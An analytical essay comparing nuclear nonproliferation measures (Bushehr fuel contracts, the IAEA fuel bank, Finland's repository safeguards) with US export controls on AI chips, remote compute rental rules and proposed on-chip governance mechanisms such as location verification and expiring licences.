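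Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Washington had approved ten buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing was the main obstacle. In July it reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

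On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October. The reported stockpile would be worth about $15 billion at $25,000 a chip, which is hard to reconcile with those sales. Some of the stockpiled chips may not have counted as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high. The January rule still allows licences, but as of early December Nvidia has no plans to use them.

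### Why weaker chips are not like weaker uranium

Lower enrichment makes a bomb much harder to build because it steeply raises the amount of uranium needed. A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 93% can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kg, while at 20% it takes roughly 800 kg. Below about 5%, no amount will explode. A converted research reactor typically holds a few tens of kilograms of uranium, so a thief would have to steal from many reactors and then build an impractically heavy device. Kemp and colleagues worry about fuel enriched to just under 20% because power reactors would hold tonnes of it.

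Chips have no such threshold. An H20 does about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, so a buyer needs 6.7 times as many to do the same work in the same time. At 40% of full speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The same run would take about 195,000 H20s and nearly four times as much electricity. It would cost much more, and linking that many chips would be difficult, but it would produce the same model.

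Recent orders show buyers making up for weak chips by ordering more of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that Nvidia can still sell in China, for about $11,400 each (BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)). Nvidia may deliver only 5–10% of these orders because factory capacity, rather than the export rule, limits it to at most three million cards worldwide in 2027.

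The fuel programme tries to take HEU out of civilian use everywhere, including in the United States, whereas American companies can still buy the strongest chips in unlimited numbers. The weaker chips exist only to keep China behind, so the chip policy deliberately reduces performance for Chinese buyers, while reactor engineers spent decades trying to preserve it for their users.

### Training and inference on restricted chips

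DeepSeek gave the most detailed account of training on restricted chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s for about two months. The H800 is slow at exchanging data with other chips, so DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code to manage the traffic and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for it. It also used 8-bit numbers for much of the work and a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text.

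If those 20 blocks were the only processing power lost, cutting the link speed by more than half reduced the chip's usable processing power by about 15%, and working around the cut also took a lot of skilled engineering. This mild penalty supports BIS's decision to stop relying on link speed. Restrictions on processing power are harder to work around, because the only substitutes for the missing operations are more chips or better algorithms. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

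Inference depends more on memory. To answer one user, a chip must read the model's weights from memory for each token, or fragment of a word, it generates. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second, an H100 about 48 times and an H200 about 69 times. By this measure the H20 is faster than the H100, though it is far weaker for training. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. Its low processing power also makes it slow to process long prompts.

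The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than inference. That made sense when officials worried mainly about who could build the best models, but it makes less sense now that developers use inference to generate training data and run large numbers of AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the three Chinese companies want their new cards mainly for inference. A year earlier, they had shown little interest in the similar RTX 6000D because they hoped for something better.

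### Revenue and dependence

Supporters argue that the sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's chips and software. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS. Huang argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, some 13% of its total, and Huang has put the potential market at $50 billion a year. Each Nvidia chip sold there might also take a sale from Huawei and leave it less money to spend on catching up.

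The revenue matters less to Nvidia now. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales was about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and Nvidia is struggling to make enough chips for its other customers. The 25% tariff would have raised at most $600 million.

In Rhodium Group's account, supporters of chip sales to China are betting that Chinese dependence will give the United States leverage. Reactor fuel offers a precedent, because American supplies gave Washington a way to press foreign operators to convert. But those operators wanted the fuel and had few alternatives, while Beijing sees dependence as a danger and is limiting imports even though its companies are desperate for chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier.

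Opponents emphasise how much computing power the sales would add. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered the mainland, they would add about 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. In one cluster, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five days. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the January rule would allow up to 900,000 such chips, twice what China could make in 2026. Huawei's output depends largely on factories and memory, so at first American chips would probably add to its sales rather than replace them.

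Jenkins accuses the administration of ignoring its own rules to please business. That overstates the case, since BIS changed the licensing policy through a published rule. But Jenkins's broader complaint is fair. The administration says it wants a commanding lead in AI while approving sales that would narrow it. Rhodium Group describes another reason some people oppose the sales. They want American companies to slow down for safety, and think the United States can risk that only if China slows down too.

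## Fuel supply to Bushehr, the IAEA fuel bank and renting AI compute remotely

A supplier can keep the sensitive equipment and sell only what it produces, instead of selling a weaker product. A nuclear supplier can sell a country finished reactor fuel, so the country doesn't need centrifuges. An owner of AI chips can keep them in its data centre and rent out time on them. In both cases the customer depends on the supplier. This dependence appeals to governments worried about proliferation but puts off many customers.

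### Russia's contract for Bushehr

West German engineers began building a nuclear power station near Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, in 1975 and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site in the 1980s. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish one reactor of about 1,000 megawatts. The United States objected for years, partly because the spent fuel would contain plutonium.

Russia and Iran dealt with that objection in a February 2005 contract under which Russia would supply the fuel for the first ten years and take it back after use. Deliveries began in December 2007, and the reactor started sending electricity to the grid in September 2011. The UN Security Council's 2006 sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme exempted fuel of this kind.

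A reactor the size of Bushehr's needs about 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year. By Iran Watch's figures, enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 3,900 SWU, so a plant just large enough to fuel Bushehr could make the material for about 25 bombs a year. The reactor also discharges more than 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing over 200 kg of plutonium, or at least 25 significant quantities. Importing the fuel removes the civilian reason for an enrichment plant, and returning the spent fuel removes the plutonium.

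Spent fuel has to cool in a pool for several years before it can be shipped back, so some is always at the plant. The risk is limited because Iran has no known reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and inspectors, who have been back to Bushehr since the 2026 war began, can count the fuel assemblies.

### Why Iran enriched anyway

Iran was already building its enrichment plant at Natanz when an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and Iran kept building after signing the fuel contract. Russia proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian soil in 2005. The next year six governments offered guaranteed fuel supplies. Both offers would have required Iran to stop enriching at home, and it accepted neither.

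Iranian officials had real grievances about foreign suppliers. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent a billion dollars towards its plant, but never received any enriched uranium. After the revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tehran's research reactor. In 2007 Russia held back the first fuel for Bushehr for months, blaming late payments. Many observers suspected that Moscow was also putting pressure on Iran over enrichment.

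These grievances explain why Iran might want a guarantee, but not the programme it built. The 3,132-centrifuge plant in Iran Watch's calculation would need about seven years to enrich one year's fuel for Bushehr, yet it could make the material for five bombs in 496 days. Bushehr also uses Russian-designed fuel assemblies, so enriched uranium alone would not have kept it running. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. A fuel contract can satisfy a government that wants electricity, but it offers much less to one that wants to keep open the option of a bomb or regards enrichment as a national right.

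A smaller deal failed in 2009 over the timing of the exchange. Iran was to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for the Tehran reactor in return. Western governments wanted the uranium out of the country before the fuel arrived, and the fuel would take about a year. Iran wanted to exchange them at the same time. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying that it would make the fuel itself.

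### The reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank is meant for countries that fear this kind of interruption. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed it in 2006 and offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States gave nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan provided a site at a metal plant in Oskemen, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

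The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders, enough for one full core of a reactor like Bushehr's. By Iran Watch's figures, the same uranium could supply about 200 bombs if someone with centrifuges finished enriching it, so the IAEA attaches strict conditions:

- The country's supply must have failed for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical, and it must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere.
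- It must have full safeguards in force, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material and have no safeguards dispute with it before the board.
- It must pay the market price in advance, so that the agency can replace what it sells.
- It may use the uranium only to make reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank. Its supporters can fairly say that it may still be useful as insurance, and ordinary trade has been reliable enough that most countries with nuclear power import their enriched uranium. But the bank's conditions exclude the hardest cases, such as Iran in 2025, when the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. A factory also has to turn the bank's uranium into fuel assemblies, and for some reactors few factories can do that.

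Many developing countries distrusted the idea of a fuel bank from the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and they feared that supplier countries would use guaranteed fuel to argue that nobody else needed enrichment plants. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, 28 members voted in favour and six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. To win that support, the agency let countries use the bank without giving up enrichment. The offer therefore reassures countries that were not planning to enrich, without restricting those that are.

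### Renting chips instead of selling them

A company that rents out AI chips has more control over them than Russia has over Bushehr. The customer never possesses the chips, and the company can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could help governments by securing their systems, keeping records, checking customers' activities and enforcing rules. They could do much of this without reading customers' data, though judging what a job is for may require more information.

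Cloud companies can also stop a service within minutes, whereas if Russia stopped supplying Bushehr, the reactor could run on the fuel already in its core until the next refuelling, perhaps a year later. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

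The same thing can happen with a trained model, which the customer can download as a file. The owner of the chips can refuse to run more jobs, but cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded.

| | Fuel for Bushehr | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier keeps | Enrichment plants | The chips |
| When a cut-off takes effect | At the next refuelling | At once |
| What the customer has afterwards | Spent fuel, which it must return | A trained model, which it can copy |
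| What the supplier can check | Numbered fuel assemblies, with IAEA inspectors | The customer's identity and use of the chips |

Control over rented chips therefore has to work before a training run finishes. A customer with 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month. The nearest equivalent to taking back spent fuel would be to keep the finished weights in the owner's data centre and let the customer use the model only there. Few developers would accept that, because the weights are what they paid for. The owner keeps control for longer over customers who rent chips to run a model, since they need the chips every day.

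### The gap in American export rules

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. Shipping a chip or sending someone software code counted as an export, but letting a foreigner use software on an American server did not, as long as the user could not download it and received no controlled technology.

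By 2026 this distinction had become valuable to Chinese companies. BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to them or their foreign subsidiaries. But a Singaporean company could buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance or Alibaba. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that serving such customers was legal until the new rule. Megaspeed became the best-known company in this business.

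BIS had begun to deal with remote users in January, in its policy on selling H200s to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, but only for chips sold under licences under this policy. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill that month to let BIS control remote access directly.

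### The rule of November 2026

The new rule controls chip exports according to how the data centre will use the chips, and does not treat renting as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will decide applications case by case.

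"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit seems to apply to the combined use of all such customers at a data centre. If so, ten Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s at the same site would exceed it. Linked sites count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

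The restriction still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian banks and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator must then get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. A manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made server, because the rule lacks the exemption that export law often gives to foreign products with only a small share of American parts. Nuclear suppliers impose a similar duty on their buyers.

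Online shops and social media companies may still rent any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show. BIS considers these systems harmless, and the exemption spares a large, ordinary business. But the same chips can train a language model, so a data centre would have to confirm that a customer such as ByteDance was using them only for recommendations. That is harder than checking who ultimately owns the customer, which BIS expects data centres to do.

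A separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who rents the chips. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must file monthly reports to remain so, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to buy chips that it will rent to Chinese companies above the limit.

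Most of the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily reach chips that are already installed in Malaysia, so its main threat is to deny the owner new ones. That threat should work on a cloud company that has to keep buying newer chips to stay competitive, but it would matter less to an operator that planned to run one large job and then close.

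BIS has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, so the rule appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

### Objections to the rule

BIS published the rule without first asking for comments, citing its powers under a 2018 export control law, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, which advises affected companies, expects the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of those comments. It also describes BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals as significant but "contestable". Companies that relied on BIS's old opinions about cloud computing have good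 reason to worry about those claims, because they could face penalties for contracts they believed were lawful.

The law firm is also concerned about the burden of checking customers. A Chinese company can rent through subsidiaries and brokers, and export law treats a seller as knowing something if it ignored obvious warning signs. A small data centre may decide that refusing every customer with a Chinese connection is safer than investigating each one. That would extend the rule's effect well beyond the large users BIS is worried about.

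Governments in the region object more to the unequal treatment. Garekar reports that Singaporean and other non-American operators will face strict licensing, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt from the country-based requirement. Singapore's ministries say they are talking to American officials about "trusted access" for local companies and do not condone using Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia has told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect the closer scrutiny to slow growth.

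The American exemption has a practical justification, since BIS can punish a company at home more easily than one abroad. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, so officials in Singapore or Jakarta may find it hard to tell how much of the rule is about security. Fuel suppliers faced the same suspicion when they urged other countries not to enrich uranium.

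### Chips for Peace

So far, the United States has mostly told countries what they will lose. In *Chips for Peace*, an article on the legal site Lawfare named after Atoms for Peace, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) of the Institute for Law & AI proposes also offering them something. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating the development of the most advanced AI at home and to sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to coordinating, for example through export controls on chips, to prevent countries outside the group from undermining the first two commitments.

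Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let any country that met the safeguards buy chips. O'Keefe's proposal puts more weight on sharing benefits, which could mean giving a country cheap use of a finished model for its hospitals and schools without giving it any chips. This would avoid the worst mistake of Atoms for Peace, which spread reactors, training and highly enriched uranium before effective inspections existed. A country that only uses a model over a network learns far less about building one than India learned about nuclear technology from its Canadian reactor.

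For the same reason, some governments would refuse. Countries that wanted their own AI industry would see an offer of finished services much as Brazil and Argentina saw the fuel bank. The offer is also less valuable than it was in 2024, because anyone can now download models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. A country that wants an AI medical assistant can get one without accepting conditions. It may still need help with the chips to run it, so shared computing could be a better incentive than shared models.

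### The Emirates bargain

The United Arab Emirates has accepted this kind of bargain in both nuclear power and AI. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it renounced enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, and its four power reactors at Barakah run on imported fuel. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are due to run most of the computing. Its developers planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

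The United States has since loosened its export controls on the United Arab Emirates. It issued the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in July 2026, four months before it imposed new licence requirements on Singapore and Malaysia.

The Emirates' main concession on AI was to distance itself from China. O'Keefe would also ask members to regulate their own developers, but the American deals with Gulf states put much less emphasis on this. Renting compute at the campus also differs from ordinary remote renting because the chips are on Emirati soil. An American operator can cut off a customer there, but it could not stop the Emirati government from seizing the building. The designers of the 1946 plan for international ownership had the same worry about host governments seizing enrichment plants.

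### A reserve of compute

No international body is known to run a compute reserve like the IAEA's uranium bank. The closest arrangements are shared public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and is open to researchers from participating European countries. Those countries contribute money to join but do not have to give up anything else.

A reserve of chips would also be more expensive to maintain than one of uranium. The $150 million that paid for the fuel bank would buy about 6,000 H100s at $25,000 each, not counting buildings and electricity. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 16 months to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Unlike the uranium, the chips would be outclassed within about four years. It might be better to have contracts with several cloud companies to provide capacity to any member that lost its supplier for political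 reasons. The reserve would then always have current chips, and members could run hospitals' or banks' systems on it while they found a new supplier.

Such a promise would address a justified fear. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara was operating legally under Indian law. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A country could protect itself by renting from companies in several places, much as a power company buys uranium from more than one source. But nearly all the best chips fall under American export law, wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it, so Washington could still give several suppliers the same order.

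## Inspection built into Finland's spent-fuel repository and governance built into chips

A cloud company can watch how customers use the chips in its building, but a company that sells chips usually loses track of them after delivery. Several engineers have proposed building the means of inspection into the chips. The IAEA encourages designers of nuclear plants to do something similar, which it calls safeguards by design. Finland's spent-fuel repository is a good example, because nobody will be able to measure the fuel again once it is buried.

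### Planning for inspectors

IAEA inspectors rely on cameras, detectors and seals, which need wall brackets, cable ducts, cabinets and attachment points. Whitlock (2025), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, explains that these are cheap to include early in the design but expensive to add once the design is final or the plant is built. Early planning also helps staff know where the cameras point, so they are less likely to block one by mistake and oblige the agency to follow up.

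The practice is voluntary and adds nothing to a country's legal duties, and people were doing it before it had a name. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, refuel while running, so inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count the fuel. From the late 1970s, Canadian researchers helped develop monitors that track fuel bundles as they leave the core of the standard CANDU design. At Rokkasho, the IAEA and the operator began planning together in the late 1980s. Even there, protecting shared instruments against tampering came late and cost a lot, so starting early doesn't guarantee that planners will think of everything.

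### Fuel that nobody can measure again

Finland has two nuclear power stations and will bury their spent fuel at Olkiluoto, an island on the west coast. The fuel will first spend 20 to 50 years in cooling pools. Machines at an encapsulation plant will then seal it in copper canisters, which will go into holes in the rock about 430 metres down, in a repository called Onkalo (NEI Magazine's *Posiva repository clears safety review*). Opening a welded canister destroys it.

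The operating licence covers 6,500 tonnes of fuel in about 3,300 canisters. At roughly 1% plutonium, the fuel would contain 65 tonnes of plutonium, or about 8,000 significant quantities, an average of two or three per canister. The fuel also becomes easier to handle with time, because much of its penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. After 300 years only about a thousandth of the caesium will remain, but nearly all the plutonium-239 will still be there, so a later government might want proof of what is in the rock.

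For decades, inspectors counted spent-fuel assemblies and looked for the faint blue light that spent fuel gives off under water. In 2018, Finnish regulators wrote in the bulletin of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, that no existing method could reliably detect the removal of less than half of an assembly's rods. *Safeguards Verification Concept for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Honkamaa, Moring and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring every assembly before burial with the most sensitive method available. Most of the paper's contributors work for the organisations that will inspect the site.

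Finland chose two instruments, which will sit on one rack in the storage pool. The first has detectors that circle the fuel assembly and record gamma rays from every side. Software turns the readings into an image that can reveal a single missing rod. The second counts neutrons with and without a cadmium shield, which stops neutrons from bouncing back into the fuel and splitting more atoms. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratio of the two counts was between 1.03 and 1.05 for most of the fuel measured, compared with a theoretical 0.97 for fuel that causes no further fission. The ratio makes it easy to tell whether fissile material is present, but it is harder to work out how much.

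The planners chose to measure the fuel at the storage pool and keep the cask under surveillance on its short journey to the encapsulation plant. Measuring at the plant, just before welding, would leave the least opportunity to swap the fuel. But the plant has nowhere to set aside a doubtful assembly, so an unclear result would stop the line and put inspectors under pressure to approve the assembly. The plant has a spare measuring station in case the surveillance fails.

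Each shipment will carry 36 assemblies, and measuring each one takes about five minutes. If 3% of measurements failed, about one assembly per shipment would need more attention, so Honkamaa and colleagues want a success rate above 99%. They propose a traffic-light signal to tell the operator how to proceed. Nobody may close the cask until inspectors have concluded that all 36 assemblies match their declarations.

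Other equipment will protect the canisters and the rock. Lam Redondo, in *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories*, describes remote monitoring and laser scans of each canister's weld, whose pattern would change if someone opened the canister. Seismic sensors could detect anyone digging towards the tunnels. Lahti and Mustonen, who work for Posiva, which owns the repository, write in *Implementation of Safety, Security and Safeguards in the Finnish Encapsulation plant* that seismic monitoring began when excavation did. They say Posiva uses the same techniques for its own safety and security.

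### Agreement before construction

Posiva, the Finnish regulator STUK, the European Commission's nuclear inspectors and the IAEA worked out the arrangements. STUK published a preliminary concept for safeguarding the encapsulation plant in 2002, 17 years before construction of the plant began. The IAEA set up a dedicated project in 2012. Posiva included its own safeguards plan in its application for a construction licence, which the government granted in 2015. In 2021 the organisations had still not settled some questions, including who would own the measuring instruments.

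They also had to plan for equipment that nobody has invented yet. Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, so *Safeguards by Design at the Encapsulation Plant in Finland* (Ingegneri, Zein and colleagues, 2014) called for enough flexibility to change instruments later without disrupting the plant or its licence. The cost of the safeguards equipment does not seem to be public.

By October 2025 the inspectors had most of their equipment in place and Posiva had completed a trial run of the encapsulation plant. The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK must still do a final inspection and that Posiva has given no detailed schedule for starting. The evidence for the Finnish approach is incomplete because,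 although inspectors had tried the instruments on 155 assemblies by 2025, nobody has buried any fuel, and Finland has given no sign of wanting to cheat.

### Five mechanisms for chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a four-step scale to rate 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already work, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, ones that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the paper's ratings for the five proposals closest to instruments built into a plant.

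| Mechanism | On chips shipped by December 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Optional Nvidia software | Near-term; hardware that resists tampering requires R&D |
| Secure identity | Secret keys in Nvidia's H100 and later chips | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D against hostile states |
| Signed usage records | Unprotected performance counters | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | None known on AI chips | Requires R&D |
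| Limits on linking chips | None that tie a chip to an approved group | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size |

### What a signal delay proves

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time *t* sets a maximum distance:

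d ≤ v × t / 2

The signal's speed, *v*, is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in empty space. Suppose a customer says its chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 km away by fibre, and at most 600 km away even at the speed of light in empty space. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan or farther north in China, because Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

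A reply after 30 milliseconds would be ambiguous, because the chip could be in southern China or in Johor on a congested network. A slow reply therefore cannot show that a chip is in China, although a fast one can rule that out. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out, which leaves almost no time for processing on the chip and delays in the local network.

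*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the location-check system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A smuggler could not make a chip in China look closer by relaying messages through Johor, because the messages would still have to travel to China and back. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could leave a small computer in Johor to respond in its place. Disconnecting the chip would be simpler, and the regulator would then learn only that it had stopped responding. A location check also would not catch a Chinese company that rented the chip while it stayed in Malaysia.

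### Identity and usage records

The location check depends on a secret key that Nvidia fuses into each H100 during manufacture. The chip can use this key to sign a report about its firmware, and an outsider can check the signature. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have produced the right signature, even with genuine serial-number stickers.

Nvidia built this feature to assure cloud customers that their data was safe from other users of the same machines. To be useful for governance, it would have to withstand the chip's owner, who can spend months working on the chip in a laboratory. Researchers published a series of attacks on Intel's older secure areas even without that advantage. A cryptographic method fixed in hardware also cannot be replaced if someone later breaks it. Protected computing on the H100 mainly suited work on single chips, whereas large training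 runs use thousands. Nvidia markets its newer Blackwell chips as extending the protection to groups of linked chips.

To record usage, a chip would count its operations and sign the total. Inspectors could then compare the total with the declared jobs instead of estimating it from power readings. The H100 already counts operations, memory use and traffic with other chips, but these counters are meant for debugging. Software can reach them through the firmware, so an owner might be able to alter the figures.

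A more secure design would place a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case, where it would check everything entering and leaving the AI chip and erase its secrets if someone broke in. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip. By one estimate, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to put enough metered chips into use. If work began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Even accurate metering would not show what the computing was for.

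### Licences that expire and links that slow down

A chip with an expiring licence holds an allowance that falls as it computes, and it needs a new signed licence when the allowance runs out. In one design, about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would check the licence independently, so disabling a few would achieve nothing. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that such small blocks leave room for protection against skilled attackers. Under another scheme, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100. Intel has sold a similar way to unlock features on ordinary processors.

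Licences would have to be short. If they lasted a month, the owner of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, before the licences expired. But short licences would make every customer depend on frequent approval, and a fault or a stolen signing key could stop thousands of compliant data centres. Whoever issued the licences would also hold enormous power over other countries. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

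The remaining proposal would limit how fast a chip can communicate outside a small approved group. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 for the links between H100s. Sending a 100-gigabyte update for a model with 100 billion parameters would take 100 seconds under the limit and about a tenth of a second over the H100 links. A conventional large training run combines updates about once a second, so the limit would make such a run impractically slow.

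New training methods weaken this case. The scattered computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so a 100-second exchange would add only about 4% to the running time. It is unclear whether developers can train the best models with so few exchanges. The limit would also hurt scientists who need fast links for climate models and other simulations, and nobody has established a speed that would stop large AI training without hurting their work.

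### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are located. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop exported AI chips from being diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could verify location through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. These methods would not let anyone switch a chip off.

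In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately told him otherwise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he described the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to questions from MIT Technology Review, which interviewed him.

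Nvidia's main public objection is that a back door or off-switch built into a chip would create a weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post. This argument is strong against off-switches but much weaker against location checks, which use a key the chip already has. Reber did not object to optional tools that the customer controls.

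Nvidia has since moved closer to what the bill's supporters want. In December 2025 it announced optional software for monitoring a data centre's chips, including their location. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Three days later, at a televised hearing before senators, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

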